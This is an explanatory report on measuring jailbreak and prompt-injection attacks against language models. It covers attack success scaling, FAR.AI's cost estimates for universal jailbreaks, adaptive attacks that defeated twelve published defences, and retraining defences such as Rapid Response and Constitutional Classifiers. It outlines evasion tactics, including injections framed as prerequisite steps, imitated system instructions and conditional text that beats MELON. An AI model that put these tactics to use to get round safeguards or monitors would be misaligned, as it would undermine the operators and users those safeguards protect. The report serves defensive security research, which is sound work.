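Harmful requests differ in difficulty too, and the formula for a single p gives badly wrong answers for a mixture. Suppose a tester has four equal-sized groups of goals, with success chances per attempt of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The average is 2.8%. The table compares this mixture with a set of goals that all have a 2.8% chance.

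| Attempts at each goal | Goals achieved in the mixture | Goals achieved if every chance is 2.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 25% |
| 100 | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 68% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 91% | Nearly 100% |

Attacks reach the easy goals quickly, and most later attempts go to the hard ones. Nearly a third of the goals would still be unmet after 1,000 attempts, though a tester who knew only the average would expect almost all of them to be met within a few hundred.

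*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced a well-known attack of this kind, in which a program sends many randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the first success. The researchers found that its results roughly fitted a power law. If ASR is the success rate per goal after N attempts at each goal, then

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the attack. When the attack has achieved most of the goals, the left-hand side is close to the share of goals that remain. If b is 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts only halves that share.

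For a single goal, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially rather than as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the power law appears when researchers average over many goals, many of which have a very small p. After n attempts, nearly all the goals with p far above 1/n have been achieved, and nearly all those with p far below 1/n have not. The share that remains is therefore roughly the share of goals with p below 1/n. If the share of goals with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, then the remaining share is proportional to (1/n)^b, which is the power law.

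If a defence cuts every p by a factor of ten, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to get the same results. But if b is 0.3 and the attacker's budget is fixed, the defence only doubles the share of goals that survive.

The 2024 researchers used their power law to predict results from a tenth as many attempts. Such forecasts are convenient for testers with small budgets, but they call for caution because *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates do not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the curve turns exponential after very many attempts, which the paper attributes to the limited number of goals in the test sets. The curve for the mixture above also turns exponential, because after 10,000 attempts only the hardest group is left and all its goals have the same p.

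The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that the difference can come only from randomness in how the attacker writes the prompt or in the target or its defence. If both are fixed, every attempt gives the same result. The paper recommends checking for variation by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

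It also gives a formula for estimating how many attempts an attacker would need to get a first success. If k of M recorded attempts succeeded, the first success in a random ordering of them comes on average at position (M + 1) ÷ (k + 1). With four successes in 100 attempts, that is about position 20, which costs about 40 cents to reach at $0.02 an attempt.

Any such price depends on what counts as a success. In Nguyen and colleagues' test with 100 replies to each of 50 harmful requests, one automated judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, another for 80%, and a third for 100%. A lenient judge makes an attack look cheaper than it is because it counts replies that would be useless to the attacker.

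### FAR.AI's prices for universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues measured what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for four companies' leading models in July 2026. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote a program that could combine them into over 100 million templates. They drew 1,000 templates at random, and their experienced tester put together another 500.

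They tested the templates on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half the requests asked for dangerous technical details without stating a purpose, and the other half made the harmful purpose clear. A reply counted as a success only if automated judges found that it complied, addressed the actual request, and contained at least half the harmful details on a checklist for that request.

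Running every template on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested them in three stages. They first tried each template on eight requests per domain and kept it if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining templates on 24 different requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, they ran the templates that were left on all 72 requests and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain.

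| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random templates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert templates | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The tester's experience made a large difference. For Grok 4.5, 6% of random templates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of expert ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert templates mostly exploited the same weak domains as the random ones, but they did so more reliably and more often worked in several domains at once.

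When the researchers sent each request to Grok 4.5 ten times without a jailbreak, it helped at least once with 15 of the 180 technical requests, but with none of the 180 requests that stated a harmful purpose.

### What the prices mean

The $58 and $278 are averages: the researchers divided their spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. A real attacker needs only one, and many of those found were close variants of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find the first one and confirm that it is reliable. Roughly,

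cost = price per attempt × templates tried before one works × attempts per template.

The calculation assumes that an attacker tries each template on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about 100. The estimated cost is higher when the successful templates are near-duplicates, because there are then fewer separate weaknesses to find. Finding the first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the researchers found no universal jailbreak for either model.

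Without the quick first test, the attacker's median cost across the five domains would rise from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The choice of measure can change which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names cyber as the cheapest domain for Grok 4.5, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. But by the estimated cost of finding the first jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where the search succeeded, at $206. The announcement also says $58 is enough for an attack that worked in every domain, which does not match the full report's result for biology.

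That result for biology is less certain than the others. When people checked a sample of replies, they found that the automated judges had missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. If the judges missed a third of every template's successes, even a template that always worked in biology would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. Ten templates did pass in biology on Grok 4.3, so the misses cannot be that evenly spread, but some templates that fell short may have been good enough for an attacker.

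In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, Gleave offers another explanation for the strong results in biology, which is that developers began their safeguard work with biology and that harmful biology questions are easier to separate from harmless ones. Both explanations could be partly right.

### Models with no universal jailbreak found

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could estimate only a minimum cost of finding one. A failed search is still evidence that successes are rare. If 3 in every 1,000 templates worked, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 1,000 randomly drawn templates did. So if none of the 1,000 work, we can be 95% confident that the true share is lower, and that an attacker drawing from the same pool would need to try more than 300 templates on average. By similar reasoning, the researchers estimate that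 finding a universal jailbreak with their method would cost at least $14,200, if one exists.

The limit is the same $14,200 for every model and domain where they found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't show which of these is hardest to break. It also applies only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's software and combines the same techniques in the same way.

The researchers left out adaptive attacks, which adjust the prompt based on the target's replies, because running them on so many templates and requests would have cost too much. Even the follow-up messages were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can work especially well against the most robust models, where fixed prompts stop making progress. An attacker who learns from failures might therefore pay less than the $14,200.

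Well-defended models take more effort to break, but people have broken them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, Davies reports that the testers found jailbreaks for every frontier model they examined, though newer safeguards had made this much harder. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, while FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for an open-weight model. At an assumed $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000 before query fees. If the resulting prompt were used 500 times, that would be $24 per use.

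### What the attacker gets for the money

Jailbreaks that cost the same can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. Some early jailbreaks made models less capable as well as more compliant. The Cognitive Revolution cites one study in which accuracy fell by up to 92%, and a newer one in which frontier models lost almost no accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when Struppek and colleagues jailbroke it. Defenders should therefore not assume that a jailbroken model will give poor answers.

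AI companies are beginning to rate jailbreaks by more than whether they work. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade them by the capabilities they unlock, their scope, and how easy they are to deploy. Software companies use a similar scale, called CVSS, to decide which flaws to fix first. DeepSeek's public jailbreak would presumably score high for ease of deployment under the Forum's proposal, since anyone could copy it and use it at once.

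The price of jailbreaking a particular model goes out of date quickly. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, still gave the July results in November 2026, although all four companies had released newer models by then. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security vendor's ranking, puts the newer Grok 4.7 third, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. That is a reason not to assume that the $58 price for Grok 4.5 still applies to Grok 4.7, though F5 uses its own tests and doesn't give a price for a universal jailbreak.

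## Why fixed defences fail against a continuing search

A static defence stays the same while the attacker searches. Its developers usually test it on a list of known adversarial prompts and report how few still work, but attackers can go beyond that list and keep changing their prompts until one succeeds. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacking eight defences this way and getting past all of them, with success rates above 50%.

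In a study that came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and some against injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose and tuned attacks for each defence, and these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

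### The test of twelve defences

The researchers tested two of the jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They tested most of the injection defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles messages, files and travel bookings, and the attacker controls some of the text it reads.

Besides the evolutionary search, which used 800 queries per scenario, the researchers used a reinforcement learning attacker. It had 32 sessions of five attempts at each goal and could read the method section of the defence's paper. They used a gradient attack on only one defence. More than 500 people also attacked the AgentDojo defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

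| Type of defence | Defence | Automated attack | Success rate per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Search | 99% |
| Instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% |
| Instructions in the prompt | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
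| Training on attacks | Meta SecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Detector | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| Detector | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
| Detector | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| Detector | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Hidden prompt | MELON | Search | 76%, or 95% with its design known |
| Hidden prompt | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The figures for the detectors and the first two prompt defences come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The percentages are not a ranking of the defences, because the benchmarks, models and attacks differ. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they did not just exploit flaws in the scoring.

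Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Of the results against these two defences, AgentDojo's own fixed attack had its lowest success rate, 1% of scenarios, against Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist injections. The search raised that rate to 99%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded in 28% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the markers barely helped on that model even before the search.

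The same kinds of attack worked with and without the added instructions. A common technique was to present the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before carrying out the user's request. Repeating the request does not stop this, because the agent already processes the attacker's task as part of that request.

### Training on known attacks

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will resist others too. Meta SecAlign's developers reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search reached 96% against the same defence. When the reinforcement learning attacker beat defences of this type, it mostly did so by imitating system-level instructions.

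A test on a fixed list measures something different from what an attacker needs. If s(x) is the chance that prompt x succeeds against the defended model, then

result of a fixed test = average of s(x) over the prompts on the list,

attacker's result = highest s(x) among the prompts the attacker can find.

Training can teach the model to refuse the listed prompts and others like them, which brings the average close to zero, but s(x) can stay high for prompts that nobody thought to list. The developers then see a good score, especially if their test prompts resemble their training prompts.

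He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, attribute the problem to what defences learn to recognise. Most judge whether text looks like an injection, but an attacker can reword the text and still request the same action. For example, a filter trained on injections phrased as commands may miss one that presents the same action as routine business. Adding training examples helps little if they all come from a few templates.

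The same researchers retested seven defences on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. The true difference is probably smaller, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. Their own defence uses a deliberately varied set of attacks to train the model to reason about whether its next action serves the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against this defence.

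### Detectors as targets

The four detectors in the table are classifiers that screen the model's input for attacks. They are trained models too, so an attacker can search for text that they misclassify. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, so it could identify attempts that almost evaded detection.

Many of the injections that beat both the detector and the model behind it looked like ordinary office notes, and a detector strict enough to block them would also block many harmless notes. PIGuard was the most resistant detector, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either.

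### Hidden prompts and the known-design principle

MELON and Data Sentinel rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a hidden request to summarise the outside text. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the outside text probably caused it, so MELON flags an injection.

The search program beat MELON in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about how MELON works. It happened to find injections that the agent followed only in the normal run. When the researchers added a description of MELON, the program quickly began writing injections with a condition attached, so that an agent with a summarising task would ignore them, and the success rate rose to 95%. Rewording MELON's hidden request probably wouldn't have helped, since the condition would apply to any request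 for a summary.

Data Sentinel gives a detecting model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it. The attacker learned to write text that let the model repeat the key but still redefined its task. In one test, a model meant to judge whether messages were positive or negative sorted them into spam and normal mail instead, about as accurately as it would have without the defence.

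Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know how a defence works. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle for military ciphers in 1883. A good cipher stays secure even when the enemy has the machine and the manual, because its security depends only on a key that its users can change. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) applies the principle to AI agents by assuming that the attacker knows the prompt templates and the tools. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further and gives its adaptive attacker the defence's prompts and decision rules, though not its weights.

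These assumptions are realistic for most deployments. Developers publish their defences, operators copy them from the same guides, and attackers can often extract a system prompt or guess what it contains. An operator can still keep the details private to slow attackers down, but should choose a defence by how well it works once attackers know those details.

### What a fixed target gives away

When a defence never changes, everything an attacker learns about it stays true. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a game in which the defender chooses a design once and then faces an attacker who learns from every reply. It proposes judging a defence partly by its mutual information with the attacker's observations, meaning how much those observations reduce the attacker's uncertainty about how to exploit the system. By this measure, a defence that blocks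 99% of attempts could still be poor if the attacker can learn from each block what to change.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed defences against long attack campaigns. The researchers put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off, and had an evolving attacker send ten prompts per round. After 25 rounds, five common defences had leaked fragments but none had failed completely. The researchers then continued until each defence had a severe leak, roughly a single reply that gave away all three secrets.

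| Defence | Round of the severe leak | Prompts sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on incoming messages | 39 | About 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | About 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | About 840 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 | About 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | About 2,770 |

The severe leaks came suddenly, after many rounds with scores near zero. A tester who stopped at 250 prompts would have seen little sign of them. In one case the attacker noticed that a message naming the system prompt was blocked while one using a synonym got a partial answer, so it based its next attempts on the synonym.

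Each figure in the table seems to come from a single campaign, so the ranking of the defences could be partly luck. When the researchers combined the defences, only 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, and none leaked more than a fragment. The combination did much better than any single defence, though this doesn't show how it would do against an attacker with more time.

### Large budgets, score feedback and deterrence

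Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. The attackers also received feedback that many real attackers lack. The program that attacked the detectors was given confidence scores, and some of the reinforcement learning attacks used the probability of the harmful reply.

Successful searches usually needed only a small part of the large budget. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 22 with Model Armor and 46 with PIGuard. At $0.02 a query, 46 queries cost 92 cents. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, but it succeeded in at least 90% of all scenarios against Spotlighting and against Model Armor.

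Some defences worked better on a stronger model. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates too. In the human competition, MELON cut the success rate per attempt on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%, although only on one scenario.

A defence that makes attacks harder without preventing them can therefore be worth having. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors stop many unsophisticated attacks, and FAR.AI's estimates show that the price of a universal jailbreak differs greatly from one model to another. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) argues for counting calls to the target model, because each one gives the operator another chance to notice the attack and intervene. A detector that raises the number of calls from 13 to 46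 gives the operator more than three times as many chances.

This helps only if the attacker has to search on the operator's own system. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, so attackers would have needed to query GPT-5 itself. But they could do that through their own account, where the operator of an application built on GPT-5 would not see the queries.

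### Hardened prompts and layered defences in 2026

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, June 2026) tested whether a carefully worded system prompt could withstand attackers who knew about it. Five open-weight models had to report the verdict of a logic solver, a program that can prove whether a set of conditions has a solution. The attacker planted text meant to make the model report the opposite.

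With an ordinary system prompt, the attack succeeded in 61% of trials. A hardened prompt, which warned the model that outside text was untrusted and that the solver's verdict was final, reduced this to 14%. The researchers then wrote two injections to defeat the hardened prompt. One claimed that the warning did not apply to this case and succeeded 43% of the time. The other was written as if it came from a higher authority and succeeded 22% of the time.

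Without the hardening, the two new injections succeeded in 64% and 75% of trials, so the prompt still helped. But the researchers wrote them by hand, and a search would probably have found better ones. In about half of the successful attacks on the hardened prompt in the original test, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so checking only the verdict would have missed them. Huang and Deng recommend having ordinary code report the solver's answer instead of the model.

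*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a defence that marks the user's message as data and adds a safety reminder. The model then rereads its own reply in a fresh context, without the attacker's prompt, and replaces the reply with a refusal if it looks harmful.

This November 2026 design was tested on two small models with 300 harmful goals from HarmBench. The fixed test sent one prepared prompt per goal, while the adaptive attacker, another small model, had up to ten attempts. The table shows success rates per goal.

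| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

In every column, the attacker's success rate was lowest against the layered defence, but on Qwen the attacker still achieved almost half the goals. The fixed test could also have led an operator to choose the wrong defence. On Llama it showed almost no difference between Spotlighting and the safety reminder, but with ten attempts the attacker beat Spotlighting about twice as often as it beat the reminder.

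On Qwen, the fixed prompts achieved 11 of a sample of 100 goals against the layered defence. An attacker that knew only that each attempt had failed achieved 41, and one that could read the replies achieved 48, so most of the rise came from trying again. In the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, by contrast, attackers without a history never won, possibly because the defending models almost never failed on the first message and repetition alone was therefore unlikely to succeed.

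The check on replies provided most of the layered defence's advantage, while the changes to the prompt caused most of its unnecessary refusals. On harmless questions written to sound dangerous, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary users would see fewer false positives because they ask few such questions. An operator might do better by keeping the reply check and using a lighter prompt, but the researchers did not test that combination against the adaptive attacker.

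An earlier version protected only the requests that a classifier rated as risky, to avoid false positives. The classifier rated 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

*The Model Knows Better* (2026) reports a similar partial success. The defence, designed for medical AI agents, checks a claim in the text against the observations in the case. Attacks written to defeat each step of the defence succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases, compared with 19% to 52% without it. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence but could rewrite a prompt up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35%, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. The attacks differed in other ways too, but a few retries seem to have helped attackers at least as much as knowing the design.

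### Fixed rules outside the model

Some fixed defences have held up better because they do not depend on a model's judgement. Deep and colleagues tested a filter, written in ordinary code, that blocks any reply containing part of the system prompt. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks, half of which were against the filter combined with the other defences.

That result is weaker than it sounds because the scoring counted only exact secrets and long phrases copied word for word, which are nearly the same things the filter blocks. A reply that spelled a secret backwards could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for verifying such defences. The safest course is to keep secrets out of the prompt, which the researchers also recommend.

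For agents, code can restrict actions instead of text. Progent checks every action an agent attempts against a set of rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that Progent reduced the success rate of injections from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote specifically against Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They caution that this was a single hand-written attack on one small model, and that nobody has yet given defences of this type the kind of test that broke the twelve defences.

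Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text. Against these defences, injections would have failed in most of their scenarios because they arrive too late to change the plan. But such an agent cannot do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads, such as following the instructions in a customer's email. Rules about actions also do not stop a jailbreak meant only to produce harmful text.

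### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Developers now learn very little about the best models from fixed attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that human-written injections carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. In November 2026, these Google DeepMind researchers tested whether an adaptive attacker could do better.

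The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and their best prompts, and began with strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the target take an action unrelated to the user's request. These actions were mostly harmless, so the target could not avoid them just by recognising danger. Each agent could test 20 prompts per scenario, for a total of 320.

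When Gemini 4 Argon ran the agents, the attack succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon itself in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. It succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90% of scenarios with the full budget, and against each of three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash) in 99%.

Google's defences outside the model were off in these tests, so the figures do not apply to its finished products. In a smaller test with those defences on, a group of GLM-5.3 agents successfully attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios with only 25 queries each.

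Gemini 4 Argon's resistance depended heavily on which model ran the attacking agents. Argon resisted every attack within 150 queries when that model was Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash, so a developer who tested it only against those three would have recorded a perfect score.

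## Retraining the model or its filters on the attacks found

A defender who learns of a working attack can train the model or a safeguard classifier on it, together with the response they want. This is called adversarial training. Meta SecAlign's developers trained it this way before release, and a later search still found attacks that worked against it. But a defender can also retrain each time someone finds a new attack.

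### From one attack to a retrained system

One round of retraining has five steps:

1. Collect an attack that worked, from logs, paid testers or outside researchers.
2. Have a language model write variants that use the same trick for other harmful goals.
3. Retrain the model to refuse the variants, or the classifier to block them, and include harmless text in the training data.
4. Run the retrained system on ordinary traffic and count how many more harmless requests it refuses.
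5. Redeploy it, then search for attacks on the new version.

The school whose homework tutor revealed its answer key in a play could block that one message, but a pupil could then ask for a song instead. The variants should therefore include songs, letters and interviews in several subjects. The harmless text should include ordinary requests for plays, or the tutor may start refusing to help with drama homework.

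*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach as an alternative to seeking a single defence against every attack. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model summarised the trick in each example and wrote 1,000 variants per strategy. The researchers used these variants to fine-tune an open-weight classifier that checked prompts for three models, including GPT-4o.

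After retraining, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks using altered strategies, such as a different cipher, fell by a factor of more than 15. An attack that had worked half the time would then work at most about 0.2% or 3.3% of the time, respectively. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, partly because the harmless training text came from the same collection as the test requests. Writing more variants helped much more than using a better model to write them.

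These are 2024 results on older models, and the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance instead of searching for weaknesses in the retrained classifier. *Rapid Poison* reports that Anthropic's safeguards now use the method. It also describes how an attacker can corrupt the generated variants by hiding a prompt injection in an attack that the defender collects. The retrained classifier may then block harmless text or miss jailbreaks, so defenders have to treat collected attacks as untrusted text.

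### Changing the model or changing the classifier

| | Retraining the model | Retraining a safeguard classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slower, because new weights can change any reply and need broad retesting | Faster, because the classifier only allows or blocks |
| Reach | Every copy of the new weights, but not old copies that people have downloaded | Only traffic that passes through the classifier |
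| Side effects | The model may become less capable | Blocked harmless requests and extra computing cost |

An operator who rents a model through an API can put a classifier in front of it without the developer's help. A developer who releases open weights has more reason to retrain the model, since anyone who downloads it can run it without the classifier.

### Activation consistency training

Adversarial training usually needs examples of good replies. Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025 and Shah and colleagues tested in May 2026, needs only pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is a plain harmful request, which the model normally refuses, and the other is a jailbreak that disguises the same request. The method trains the model to process the disguised request as it would the plain one.

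It does this by comparing activations, the intermediate values that a model computes at each of its layers. Both prompts end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. If h_old is the original model's activation at one of these tokens and h_new is the retrained model's, then

loss = sum over layers and shared tokens of ‖h_new(disguised request) − h_old(plain request)‖².

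Training lowers this loss, so the model is in nearly the same internal state when it starts to answer either prompt. If the model refuses the plain request from that state, it should refuse the disguised one too. The researchers added a similar loss for harmless prompts, to preserve the model's other abilities.

They used about 100 jailbreak pairs for each of five open-weight reasoning models. For comparison, they also trained the models on the original model's written replies to the plain requests. They then trained a new attacker from scratch against each defended model and gave it 40 attempts at each goal. The table shows the percentage of goals achieved.

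| Model | No defence, trained attacker | Activation training, fixed attacks | Activation training, trained attacker | Reply training, fixed attacks | Reply training, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0.0 | 0 | 18.4 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 2.4 | 14 | 51.0 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 11.2 | 33 | 14.3 | 57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 15 |

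Activation training did at least as well as reply training against every trained attacker, but it reduced the models' capabilities more. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points after activation training and by 0.4 to 2.4 points after reply training.

The attackers may also have been weak. Against Qwen3-1.7B with reply training, the trained attacker achieved fewer goals than the fixed attacks, even with 40 attempts at each goal. Each attacker was trained on only about 1,800 attempts. Yin and colleagues found with GPT-5.6 Terra that an attacker may learn nothing if it starts on too hard a target, so the zeros in the table do not show that these models are safe.

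The same method did much worse against prompt injections, where the attackers practised on about 19,200 attempts. The researchers trained the models on 500 injections written from simple templates. On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections succeeded 0.7% of the time after activation training and 2.5% after reply training. But a trained attacker with eight attempts per case succeeded in 59.3% of cases after activation training and 94.4% after reply training.

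The extra attempts explain little of this gap. Eight independent attempts with a 2.5% chance each would succeed at least once only 18% of the time. The attacker had found better injections than those in the training data, although its goal was only to make the reply begin with a particular word. On Gemma-4-E4B, it succeeded in at least 96% of cases against both defences.

### Why each round needs new attacks

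In the previous section's notation, s(x) is the chance that prompt x succeeds. This chance depends on the model's weights, so adversarial training has to solve a problem with two parts:

choose the weights that minimise the average, over harmful goals, of the highest s(x) among the prompts an attacker can find.

The prompt with the highest s(x) changes when the weights change. Suppose prompt A works 60% of the time and prompt B 20%. The developer trains the model on A until it works 1% of the time, while B stays at 20%. More training on A would achieve almost nothing, but a new search would find B. The developer therefore has to search against the updated model, train on what the search finds, and repeat. OpenAI does this continuously when it trains GPT-Red together with its defending models.

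*Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for hardening classifiers, developed at the security company Palo Alto Networks. In each round, GPT-4o writes new attacks from a few examples and then answers them, and a judging model rates how harmful the answers are. Software can also reword the attacks or change their punctuation and format. Attacks that the classifier misses can serve as examples for the next round.

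The researchers tested the loop on an open detector from Protect AI. At first it correctly classified 95.9% of the prompts in the loop and 82.1% of a separate set held out for the final test. The table compares four ways of writing new attacks.

| Source of the new attacks | Original detector's accuracy on them after ten rounds | Retrained detector's accuracy on the separate set |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 93.5% | 92.8% |
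| Original examples, then reworded | 66.2% | 94.1% |
| Attacks the detector missed | 55.2% | 94.0% |
| Attacks the detector missed, then reworded | 31.8% | 94.2% |

New prompts built from attacks the detector had missed were much harder to detect, and most of the increase in difficulty came in the first round. But a detector retrained on the hardest prompts scored almost the same as one retrained on reworded ordinary attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the final test may have been too easy to show a difference.

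Most of the improvement came from fewer false positives. The original detector let through 70.4% of harmless prompts in the separate set, while most of the retrained versions let through about 90%. The original already detected more than 92% of attacks of every type, and retraining raised these rates by at most about six percentage points. When the researchers also changed the wording, punctuation and format of the test prompts, some retrained versions had detection rates for certain types of attack that were up to ten percentage points lower than the original's.

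The accuracy figures for the ten rounds come from the original detector, without retraining, and the separate set stayed the same throughout. The experiment therefore shows that the loop can find weaknesses and that retraining can reduce false positives, but not how long a new search would take to defeat the retrained detector.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A defender can also generate training data from written rules, without waiting for an attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" for their classifiers, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

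A model without safety training wrote both harmful and harmless questions and answers. The researchers translated and reworded them, put them into known jailbreak formats, and added machine-written attacks and a large amount of harmless text. They trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies token by token, so the second can stop a harmful reply partway through. To cover a new threat, a developer can change the rules for what counts as harmful and generate new data.

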